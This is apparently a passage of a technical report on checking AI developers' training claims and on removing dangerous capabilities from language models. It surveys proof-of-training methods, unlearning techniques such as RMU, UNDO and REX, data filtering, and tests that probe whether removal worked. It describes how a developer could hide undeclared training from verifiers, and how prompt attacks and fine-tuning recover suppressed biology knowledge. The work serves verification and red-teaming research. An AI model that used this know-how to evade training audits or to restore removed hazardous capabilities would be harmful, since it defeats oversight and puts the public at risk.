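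Keeping and checking basic records of AI training is already easy. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes how researchers who trained a version of OLMo 2, an openly released language model, first checked all 64 of their data files against hashes recorded when the files were written. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a platform that runs training jobs submitted by engineers, records hashes of the data and the model during the run, and issues a signed manifest.

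A manifest can prove that a file existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the developer trained the model on that file and nothing else.

A developer that deletes a model should keep the serial numbers of the drives that held it, along with the hashes and copying logs described earlier. Drive makers and cloud companies could supply their own lists of those serial numbers, much as the supplier of Iraq's Scud missiles did. Accounting for every drive would still not rule out a copy elsewhere.

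### Re-running parts of the training

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a way to check that a developer trained a model on the data it declared. They call the general aim "proof of training data". The developer has to prepare before training starts.

The developer hashes every item of training data and combines the hashes with a random number of its own to make a seed. A public procedure turns the seed into the model's random starting weights and the order in which training will use the data. Changing a single character in one document gives a different seed and a completely different order. This blocks the forgery that Thudi and colleagues described, because the developer can no longer pick convenient replacement batches after seeing the weights.

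During training the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at regular intervals. Afterwards it gives the verifier the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier then takes these steps:

1. Recompute the seed from the data, and check that it produces the reported starting weights and data order.
2. Test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that the developer says it had just seen.
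3. Look for sudden jumps in the weights or in the model's performance between checkpoints.
4. Re-run the training for every suspicious segment and a few random ones, and check that the results match the saved checkpoints to within hardware noise.

The memorisation test relies on a pattern that Choi and colleagues found in language models. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. They measure this using the loss, a number that is higher when the model predicts a text badly:

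memorisation of a text = average loss on texts held out of training − loss on that text

If the average loss on held-out texts is 3.0 and the loss on a declared training text is 2.8, memorisation of that text is 0.2. If the record is genuine, average memorisation of a segment's texts should peak at the checkpoint immediately after the segment. If the developer invented a checkpoint by averaging two real ones, there will be no peak.

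Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of an 18,000-step run. In one simulated fraud, they joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another, which would let a developer hide whatever it had used early in the second run. The memorisation test exposed the splice because the later checkpoints showed no trace of the data declared for the earlier ones. The test also detected developers who claimed to have used data they had skipped.

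### What it costs and what it misses

Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. For the 10-million-chip-hour run in the earlier example, at $2.50 per chip-hour, the tests would cost about $325,000. Re-running one of the 18 segments would cost another $1.4 million, compared with $25 million for the original run. This is affordable for a few important models, though the verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce the training.

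The memorisation test cannot detect data that the developer didn't declare, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Only re-running the segment where the data was added can reveal it. Choi and colleagues caught additions equal to 5% of a segment's data when the added text was of a different kind from the rest, and the extra training also caused a visible jump in the weights. But they acknowledge that a modest amount of data added to only a few segments would escape detection.

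This is a serious weakness in checking for dangerous capabilities. Teaching the weapons chemistry skill in the earlier example took 4,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of one segment of the 10-million-hour run. A developer could hide that training in any of the 18 segments, and a verifier who re-ran one at random would probably choose the wrong one. The method works much better against a developer that lies about a large part of its data.

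It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later rounds of training that use rewards. The model generates much of its own training material during these rounds, so the developer can't hash that material in advance. The verifier also sees the developer's data, weights and code, so Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

### Recording the training as it happens

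*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses several of these problems by checking training while it runs. Its software adds a signed record to a chain every time training updates the weights. Each record holds a hash of the data used and short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. Each update has to start from the weights the previous one produced, so an undeclared update in between breaks the chain. The software also repeats about 1% of updates, chosen at random, on the developer's own machines and checks the results.

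In their tests, this caught added data far more reliably than Choi and colleagues' statistical method. It lengthened training by at most 19% for a model with two billion weights, the largest they tried. A verifier can also get evidence that the developer did not use a particular text. That is close to the evidence needed to check a claim of filtering, but it would miss a reworded copy, which would have a different hash.

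The arithmetic for repeated updates is the same as for sampling shells. If repetition is the only check that could catch the tampering, a developer that tampers with 300 updates has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, compared with about 90% for one that tampers with ten. Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer cannot alter or imitate the sealed program that signs the records. The program runs on the developer's own computers, so a large company or a government would have the access and skills to attack it.

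Storage is another difficulty, because checkpoints of a large model take up a lot of space. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a hash of its checkpoints at regular stages and only then learns which segments the verifier will re-run. The choice depends on a random number generated after the hash is published. The developer can then delete all the other checkpoints, but nobody can go back to the deleted segments if a better test appears later. UNMOVIC advised keeping samples for this reason.

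Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle cover a whole training run, but they are still slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with only ten million weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this computation by proving facts about the finished model instead, but that leaves its training history unverified. It also matters when the developer sees the test data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) found that most of the certification schemes it examined either didn't specify this or assumed that the developer's data or model could be trusted.

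All these methods check training runs that a developer declares. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes catching undeclared runs with a device that hashes and timestamps all traffic into and out of a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic.

### When there are no records

None of this can be added after training. If a developer didn't fix its data order beforehand but kept a record of the order and the checkpoints, a verifier can still run the memorisation test and repeat some training segments, but the protection against forgery is weaker. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to fool such partial re-runs.

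If the developer kept no records, inspectors can still test a model that remains in use, and its abilities may show whether the filtering worked. If the model was deleted, they have only cloud bills, old emails and the staff's memories. A missing log is then weak evidence that the developer kept a copy, for the same reason that Iraq's missing records were weak evidence that it kept its weapons.

Interviews and whistleblowers can help because they don't depend on the developer's records. The defection in August 1995 of Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industries, led Iraq to release a large cache of documents and make a series of new admissions. Baker and colleagues recommend both for AI, but note that whistleblowing depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Hiding missiles took crews, trucks and storage sites, whereas one engineer with the right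 password can copy a model.

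## Removing one capability from an AI model that stays in use

A developer that removes one capability from a model and keeps the model in use can give inspectors the altered weights as well as its records. Whether the capability is destroyed or only suppressed depends largely on how the developer altered the weights. The methods range from brief extra training to training a new model from scratch, and those that need little compute mostly suppress the capability.

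Researchers often use two tests. WMDP, published in 2024, uses multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology and computer security as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing gives a score of 25%. MMLU covers 57 ordinary subjects, including law and history, and shows how much useful ability a model loses when a removal method is applied.

### Teaching the model to refuse or to fail

Refusal training shows the model dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines similar ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that common forms of safety training hide dangerous knowledge with very small changes to the weights.

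Unlearning tries to go further by making the model bad at the subject. The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on dangerous text, so that the right next word becomes less likely. Nothing in the method limits how bad the model may become, and the weights used to predict text about biology are also used to predict everything else. Jin, Ma and colleagues tried it in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) on Qwen3.5, an openly released model with 35 billion weights. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, but its score on the MMLU general-knowledge questions also fell, from 82.4% to 28.1%, and it could no longer solve any problems on a school mathematics test.

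A gentler version, gradient difference, adds a second goal and trains the model to minimise:

error on text to keep − error on text to forget

On Google's Gemma 4, this cut the biology score from 78.9% to 28.6%, while MMLU fell by less than four points. Jin and colleagues then gave the altered model ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of general instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. The biology score returned to 77.4%. This training could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

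### Disrupting internal representations

Each layer of a model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works on. The creators of WMDP published an unlearning method alongside it, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), that interferes with these lists. It trains the model to minimise:

‖*a*(forget) − *c* × *u*‖² + α × ‖*a*(keep) − *a*₀(keep)‖²

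Here *a* is the altered model's activations at a chosen layer, *a*₀ is the original model's, and the double bars denote the size of a difference. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a random direction *u*, so that later layers receive noise, and *c* sets how far it pushes them. The second term keeps the activations for other text close to the original model's, and α sets the weight of this term.

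RMU does much less damage than gradient ascent. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it cut Qwen3.5's biology score to 44.1% and left its MMLU score unchanged. But the same ordinary fine-tuning brought the biology score back to 78.3%. RMU trains only a few layers to redirect the model's internal activations, and a little further training seems to undo that change.

Deliberate relearning is also quick. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU to try to remove biology knowledge from a small model, then fine-tuned it on biology until it matched a model trained on the unfiltered data. This took 50 steps, compared with 350 for a model trained on strictly filtered data. *R*, the ratio of relearning steps, is about 0.14 with the filtered model as the baseline, so RMU had suppressed the biology knowledge rather than destroyed it.

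Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a similar test with medicine. Their RMU model needed a thirteenth as much relearning as a model trained on data with individual medical words and phrases filtered out (*R* of about 0.08). The same RMU model needed two thirds as much as a model trained after whole medical documents were removed (*R* of about 0.67). Removing whole documents leaves medical passages in the documents that remain, so that comparison model also started with some medical knowledge. A developer that can choose a loosely filtered comparison model can make suppression look much more like destruction.

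### Unlearning built to resist reversal

Some researchers design unlearning to withstand attackers. Sondej and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning fails because it makes the relevant parts of the network inactive, and training then can't erase them. Their method, MUDMAN, trains a copy of the model to be good at the forbidden subject, which should reactivate those parts. It then works out which weight changes would damage the copy's ability, and applies each one to the main model only if a change in the same direction would improve the model on ordinary text. It also keeps the overall size of the changes constant, because they would otherwise shrink as unlearning goes on.

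The MUDMAN paper reports tests of a method for removing a capability, covering Python programming and biology in models with 14 million to one billion weights. After a fixed amount of relearning, MUDMAN did 40% better than a simplified version of TAR, an earlier method with the same aim. The tests used only fine-tuning to recover the capability, and the paper acknowledges that further tests are needed to settle whether MUDMAN removes a capability or makes it harder to recover.

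The best weights to alter were those that can switch off a neuron, one of the network's small calculating units. According to the researchers, this works because training can't update a neuron that is off. The model may therefore resist relearning the capability partly because the usual route is blocked, while related knowledge survives elsewhere in the network.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) takes this idea further by deliberately blocking the forbidden training. The developer first runs that training, notes which of the network's internal gates open, and then pushes those gates so far shut that almost no training signal gets through. This could be a useful obstacle, but an attacker who knows the method might reset the gates. A verifier therefore can't conclude from such a model's slow learning that the capability is gone.

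### Copying the behaviour into a damaged or blank network

Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary model to imitate the answers of a model that had never been trained on the capability to be removed. The ordinary model still relearned the capability quickly. A network with random starting weights, trained on the same answers, learned it about as slowly as the model being imitated. The capability had stayed hidden in the ordinary model's old weights, and the answers passed on almost none of it.

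In practice, a developer could suppress the capability with a technique that takes little compute, then distil the suppressed model into an untrained network. The suppressed model no longer displays the capability, so the new network has little of it to copy.

Training a blank network is expensive, so their method, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model instead:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random numbers

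The copy is undamaged at α = 0, and nothing of the old network is left at α = 1 and β = 1. The developer then repairs the copy by training it on the suppressed model's answers. More damage made relearning slower, but the repair took more computation. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

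Those results come from small models. The one used to test removing a language had 100 million weights, and Lee and colleagues had trained it on equal amounts of English and Korean before removing the Korean. They also tried UNDO with WMDP on Gemma 2, which has two billion weights, but they damaged and repaired it much less. They shrank every weight by a quarter, added no noise, and repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as its original training used. Relearning became slower, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They expect that a large developer would have the resources to repair a model more thoroughly.

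UNDO also leaves two dangerous files to account for, the original model and the suppressed one used as the teacher.

### Leaving the material out of training

The most direct way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is never to train on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of filtered data, and another model of the same design on unfiltered data.

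Their filter first selected documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. The strict version removed all of these, about 8% of all the documents. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, passed them to a small classifier that checked whether each one was really about dangerous biology. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which was less than 1% of the computation used in training. At the $2.50 an hour used earlier, the run would cost $7,200.

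The filtered models were no worse than their unfiltered twin on unrelated subjects. They scored at chance on the version of the WMDP biology test that can't be passed by eliminating implausible options. Fine-tuning them on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations much as RMU does. They also resisted deliberate attempts to reteach them the knowledge with about 300 million tokens of biology text, over ten times as much as the best post-training methods could withstand.

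Each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, which is $85 at the same price. O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more. They think good training material may be the main obstacle, because the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to make and actually dangerous material would be harder to assemble. A cost standard that counts only chip time would miss most of an attacker's expense.

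Filtering whole documents is imprecise. A page on farming may include a paragraph on disease, and Shilov and colleagues note that more than half of what O'Brien's classifier flags at its most thorough setting is harmless. Rathi and Radford therefore trained a classifier to mark individual tokens. During training, the language model either learns nothing from the marked tokens or receives a placeholder in their place. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while preserving knowledge of biology.

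When placeholders replaced medical tokens in the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but not measurably worse in other subjects. However, even a small rise in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective, and a developer filtering weapons material would also need to find a classifier that can recognize it.

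Both factors grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because many safeguards weaken with scale. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models of up to five billion weights. Small models learn mostly general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger ones also learn the details of each subject, which filtering removes. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses.

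Filtering the training data suits verification because it can avoid creating a dangerous version that someone then has to delete. The developer can also support its claim with the manifest and filtering program described earlier. The main drawback is that filtering can't fix an existing model, so the developer has to train a new one.

Several leading developers have said they filter training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at such statements from companies including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and found that none gave precise details of what the company had filtered, how, how much, or whether it had worked. Roland and colleagues, however, cite a 2025 study on Anthropic's research blog that found filtering effective against information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company's general statement that it filtered its data has the same weakness as the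 sworn statements the FTC accepted.

### Confining a subject to parts that can be cut out

A developer may want to keep the capability for trusted users while giving everyone else a model without it. Some methods train the model to store knowledge of a dangerous subject in a reserved set of weights, which the developer can then delete.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training on biology articles updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The resulting model took 350 steps to relearn biology, the same as the model trained on strictly filtered data, so *R* was about 1. The method made training on general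 knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient.

The method also copes well with mislabelled text. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates them too. In a separate test with English and Spanish, a model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, its Spanish was as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

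Roland and colleagues gave each subject its own add-on module. Their main model had 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run produced the equivalent of five models trained separately on filtered data, using a fifth of the compute. Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering the data, including after a short relearning attack on half a million tokens. They don't yet know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

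These methods need a new training run, but in October 2026 Jin and colleagues published one for finished models, called REX. It works on "mixture of experts" models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on. REX proceeds in these steps:

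1. Find the eight experts in each layer that dangerous text uses much more than ordinary text does, and add copies of them.
2. Weaken the originals, then continue training so that dangerous text updates only the copies and ordinary text has to do without them.
3. Train the router to send dangerous text to the copies.
4. Delete the copies, and apply a light round of RMU to what is left.

On Qwen3.5, this cut the biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. The MMLU score fell by about five points, mostly in biology and health subjects. Qwen3.5 is much larger than the models used in the filtering studies, and the result held on two other models.

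The results of the individual steps make the removal look less like destruction. Deleting the experts without the last round of RMU left Qwen3.5 at 62.9%, so much of the knowledge was still in the rest of the network and RMU suppressed it. Jin and colleagues report that the removal survives fine-tuning, with the score rising only to 42.8%. But in that test they reattached the dangerous experts, fine-tuned the whole model, and deleted them again. A developer can do that before release, but an outsider who downloads the public model doesn't have the deleted experts. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the public version directly, on the same data without life-science material, its score rose to 63.0%. That is better than the score of about 79% with RMU alone, but far above what a model that never learned the subject would score.

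When the deleted experts were restored, the model scored 80.8% before any fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues describe this as a benefit because the developer keeps a full version for authorised users. However, the capability is therefore only blocked, and an inspector would have to ask where the deleted experts are stored.

### What the model can look up or work out

Even a perfect removal takes away only the knowledge stored in the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts but did well, much like the unfiltered model, when the prompt included the right one. An AI system that can search the web could find such documents itself.

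Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped because the model then failed to use the biology even when the prompt contained it. But no tested model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied document.

They point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it without the model. This limits the danger the model adds when the answer is a single sentence in an abstract. It is less reassuring for a stronger model, which could read fifty papers that a novice can't follow, combine them and explain where an experiment went wrong. Removing facts offers the most protection when they are secret, or so scattered and badly written up that they are hard to find.

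A model may also fill gaps by inference. A strong model that knows general chemistry may be able to derive a missing step, or propose several candidates for someone to try in a laboratory. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in those documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open problem whether harmful capabilities can emerge from training data that has passed a filter, and how much data and how large a model this would take.

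Removing knowledge still helps when the model can work it out again, because working something out takes longer than recalling it and leaves more evidence. Rathi and Radford expect that a model forced to reason at length about a forbidden subject would give a monitoring system far more to detect. This helps only while the developer runs the model and can read its reasoning, so it doesn't protect against misuse of a stolen or published copy.

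### Capabilities built on facts and on general skill

The best evidence for lasting removal concerns capabilities that rest on rare facts. A model can't reliably deduce the result of a particular experiment, so if only a few thousand documents report such results, one trained without them will lack that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for such precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic language, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones.

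Some skills can be removed or weakened. Lee and colleagues removed arithmetic, and Sondej and colleagues weakened a model's Python while preserving its English. In both cases, the researchers could separate the examples that taught the unwanted skill from the rest. This is harder for the skill of finding flaws in software, because a model learns it from ordinary programs, bug reports and corrections, which also teach it to write good code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that filtering may be unable to separate the ability to attack computer systems from the ability to defend them. Roland and colleagues likewise accept that no method may be able to cleanly separate some capabilities.

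Published results on cybersecurity can be misleading. REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on the WMDP security questions to 28.2%, close to guessing, and the score stayed there when Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the full model and deleted the experts again. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module held what the model had learned from research papers on the subject. Neither experiment tested whether the model could break into a computer. A model that has forgotten the names of all known attacks might still be able to find a new one by reading a program carefully.

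Skills that come from reinforcement learning are even harder to remove, because there are no documents to filter. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) adapts the idea of removable parts to this kind of training. When a detector flags an unwanted behaviour, training updates only a removable add-on, at double strength. The method depends on the detector recognising the behaviour, but finding software flaws may look exactly like good debugging until someone uses the result in an attack.

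A developer could therefore credibly show that a model lacks certain facts about viruses, but would find it much harder to show that a model that still programs well can no longer find software flaws.

### The methods compared

| Method | What changes in the model | Cost | Evidence of lasting removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How it responds to dangerous requests | Small | None; jailbreaks and fine-tuning can bring the capability back |
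| Raising the error on unwanted text | Weights that useful subjects also rely on | Little computation, but sometimes severe damage to general ability | Weak; on Gemma 4, ordinary fine-tuning raised the biology score from 28.6% to 77.4% (Jin and colleagues) |
| RMU | Activations for the unwanted subject | Little computation; no MMLU loss on Qwen3.5 in biology | Weak; biology relearned in 50 steps, against 350 for a filtered model (Shilov and colleagues) |
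| MUDMAN | Selected weights, where the change doesn't harm ordinary text | Little extra computation; at most one point of MMLU allowed | Better than TAR in models of up to one billion weights, but possibly only harder to recover (Sondej and colleagues) |
| UNDO | The whole network, through damage and repair | 60–80% of retraining at full strength; MMLU 4.88% lower in a lighter test | Close to filtering in small models; less clear at two billion weights (Lee and colleagues) |
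| Filtering before training | The model never learns the filtered material | Under 1% extra computation, but a new training run | Strong for facts; withstood 300 million tokens of relearning at 6.9 billion weights, but not documents in the prompt (O'Brien and colleagues) |
| Reserved weights or modules, set up before training | The part that holds the subject, which the developer deletes | A new training run, 5–6% less efficient in one study | Similar to filtering in models of up to five billion weights (Shilov and colleagues; Roland and colleagues) |
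| REX | Added experts, which the developer deletes, plus RMU on the rest | Extra training; about four to six points of MMLU when removing biology | Partial; the public Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 63.0% after ordinary fine-tuning (Jin and colleagues) |

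## Testing whether a removed capability is still in the model

A tester can question an altered model, examine its internals, or train it further to see whether the removed capability returns. Passing one of these tests can be much stronger evidence of removal than passing another. For example, some models score no better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology but regain most of their original score after sixteen steps of training.

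### Fixed question sets

Testing usually begins with a fixed set of multiple-choice questions such as WMDP. If a model's score falls from 70% to 27%, barely above guessing, the model may have lost the knowledge. It may instead have stopped choosing the right letter, or become unable to answer anything.

Fan, Wang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2027), a benchmark that first appeared in 2025. They applied twelve removal methods to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights, then recorded both the option the model chose and its free-form response to each question. A separate language model judged whether each response contained the correct answer. It judged that 70% of the original model's responses did. This fell to 16% after RMU, which scrambles internal activations, and to 38% after ELM, which trains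 a model to write about the subject like a novice. It fell to 2% after NPO, which trains the model to treat dangerous text as a bad answer.

NPO damaged the model's ability to write, although it looks like the best of the three if one doesn't read the answers. In one example, NPO had made all four options unlikely. The altered model picked the wrong one and, when answering freely, just repeated the string "@nate". The same thing happened with Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion weights. NPO and RMU left it with similar scores on WMDP (36% and 32%) and on the general-knowledge test MMLU (72% and 76%), but the RMU version still solved 90% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the NPO version solved none.

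General tests can also miss damage to a model's performance on the subjects closest to the dangerous one. For *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2027, released August 2026), Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya used another AI model to write 100 safe biology questions on topics close to those in WMDP. Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, answered 98% of these correctly before RMU and 47% afterwards, although its MMLU score fell by only about one point. The questions may have been easier than intended, since the original Llama 3 got every one right, but that makes the drop more serious. It suggests that RMU had taught the model to fail whenever the topic came up. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a related fault, in which words from the forbidden material spoil a model's answers to harmless questions that contain them.

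If a model passes a fixed question set, testers know only that it did not give the right answers to those questions in that form. The test is still worth running first because it takes little effort, and a model that fails by answering correctly needs no further testing.

### Other wordings and hostile prompts

The next step is to ask for the same facts in other ways. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tried to make Llama 3 forget 200 famous people. They measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer in four formats: a plain question, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model had to spell out letter by letter.

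Training the model to reply "I don't know" to plain questions cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on those questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions, 19% on spelled-out answers and under 6% on multiple choice. The model had learned to refuse questions that looked like the ones in its training. Gradient ascent on ordinary text about the person cut the probability by 20% on multiple choice, but by only 15% when the model had to spell out the answer, apparently because the method had made particular words less likely but not their separate letters.

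Ye and colleagues also asked about people the model was supposed to remember, and this control changed how to interpret one of their results. On Mistral, another openly released model, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% for the forgotten people and by 72% for everyone else, so the model had mostly become worse at spelling out answers about anyone.

Testers can also search for prompts that bring the knowledge out. Diamant and colleagues did this with five removal methods on two models, without further training. On Llama 3, simNPO, a variant of NPO, cut the biology score from 69% to 26%, and RMU cut it to 25%. But under the most successful prompt attack, the simNPO model scored 60% and the RMU model 28%.

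The most successful attack was usually an automated search that uses the weights to find strings of text that help recover the capability. Two attacks that needed only a chat window recovered almost nothing from Llama 3, so a tester without the weights would have passed the simNPO model. But the ELM version of Zephyr's score rose from 27% to 54% when the conversation led up to the question gradually, and to 56% when the tester put some ordinary biology questions and answers before the question.

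Diamant and colleagues tested RMU on Llama 3 with prompts, which cannot establish the robust erasure they describe. Their RMU model also fell from 60% to 40% on MMLU and answered only 26 of the 100 safe biology questions, so general damage may explain part of its resistance. Other researchers have recovered biology from RMU models by training them. Withstanding hostile prompts shows only that those prompts did not work, which is useful to a developer who keeps the weights private and wants to know what customers could do.

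### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internal activations can show whether it still has the knowledge even when it answers incorrectly. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues for testing the activations directly.

*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer by multiplying the neuron's activity by how much a small increase in that activity would change the answer's probability. A positive result means the neuron supports the answer, and a negative one means it works against the answer. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. With most of the methods tested, they stayed largely intact while the negative contributions grew. Unlearning had left the neurons that produced the fact in the model and counteracted their effect.

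If that diagnosis is right, disturbing the opposing neurons should bring the facts back, and it did. After unlearning, a three-billion-weight Llama model scored 0% on facts about celebrities. Yang and colleagues then retrained it on 30% of those facts and tested it on the rest. The score rose to 76% when the facts had been unlearned with RMU and 73% when they had been unlearned with gradient ascent. With the team's own method, which penalises the growth of opposing neurons, it rose to only 14%.

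A tester can also change a model's activations while it runs. The survey on cyber defence describes an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues removed certain patterns from the activations of a model altered with RMU. This brought its biology score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning. The researchers did not change any weights, so the knowledge needed for that score must still have been in the model.

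Finding knowledge this way is strong evidence that removal failed, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it worked. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the model's activations. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes do badly on RMU models even though the right prompts can still extract the knowledge. The knowledge may be in the weights but not in the activations the probe uses.

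### Training the model again

Relearning tests change the model's weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared these tests with prompt attacks. They used eight methods to remove dangerous biology knowledge from Llama 3, saved the model at eight stages of each method, and added one model that other researchers had published, for 65 models in all. They tried five prompt attacks and six attacks that altered the weights or activations. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples.

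The table gives WMDP biology scores for the best version from several of the methods. The last column is a score for long written answers, which drops when a model stops making sense.

| Method | After removal | Best prompt attack | Best attack that alters the model | Written answers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
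| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting, which also works on the activations, had the best balance of low biology scores and preserved ability. Prompt attacks barely changed its biology score, so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that it worked. Fine-tuning then raised the score to 66%, close to the original model's. TAR was the only method that held up well against fine-tuning, but it left the model barely able to write.

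*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same pattern on a later Llama model. Relearning raised the scores of two RMU versions by 27 to 30 percentage points, but it barely raised the scores of models whose general behaviour had collapsed. Collapsed models fail to relearn for the same reason they fail at everything else, so testers should not treat that failure as evidence that the capability was removed.

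Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning is a good guide to what future prompts might achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the removed capability as the best prompt attack. The UK's AI Security Institute then tried prompt attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 of the 65. Testers should therefore fine-tune a model even if the public will only use it through a chat window. This pattern has been observed in one family of models, though, and might not hold in others.

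Training on unrelated material can bring knowledge back too. Fan and colleagues trained the altered Qwen2.5 models on three harmless tasks. Training the NPO version to judge whether one sentence follows from another raised its WMDP score from 36% to 70%. The RMU version stayed at 32% to 36% on all three tasks but rose to 79% after 100 training steps on the biology texts.

By contrast, training on general instructions restored most of the biology knowledge lost after RMU in Jin and colleagues' tests, and the survey on cyber defence reports that Łucki and colleagues needed only ten unrelated examples to recover lost knowledge. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the model, the training text and the settings. A verifier should try several kinds and amounts of training text and use the highest score as the result.

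### Testing facts that the training did not teach

If a tester trains a model on biology and it then knows biology, the training may have taught it the subject from scratch, so relearning alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. The ratio *R* is one solution. Deeb and Roger found another, which can also measure how much of the knowledge was still there.

The test uses independent facts, so that learning some of them does not help anyone guess the rest. For example, knowing that King Juan Carlos took the Spanish throne in 1975 does not help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The developer tries to remove all the facts from the model. The tester then fine-tunes the model on most of them and asks about the others. The fine-tuning can't have taught the model those answers, so if the model now gets them right, they were still in the weights after the removal. Training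 on some of the facts seems to undo whatever was making the model fail on all of them.

In an invented example, a verifier has 1,000 four-option questions about independent facts. The original model scores 70% and the altered one 27%. The verifier fine-tunes the altered model on 800 of the questions, and it then scores 60% on the other 200. Guessing gives 25%, so only the part of a score above 25% reflects knowledge:

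share recovered = (score after fine-tuning − 25%) / (original score − 25%) = (60 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 35 / 45 = 78%

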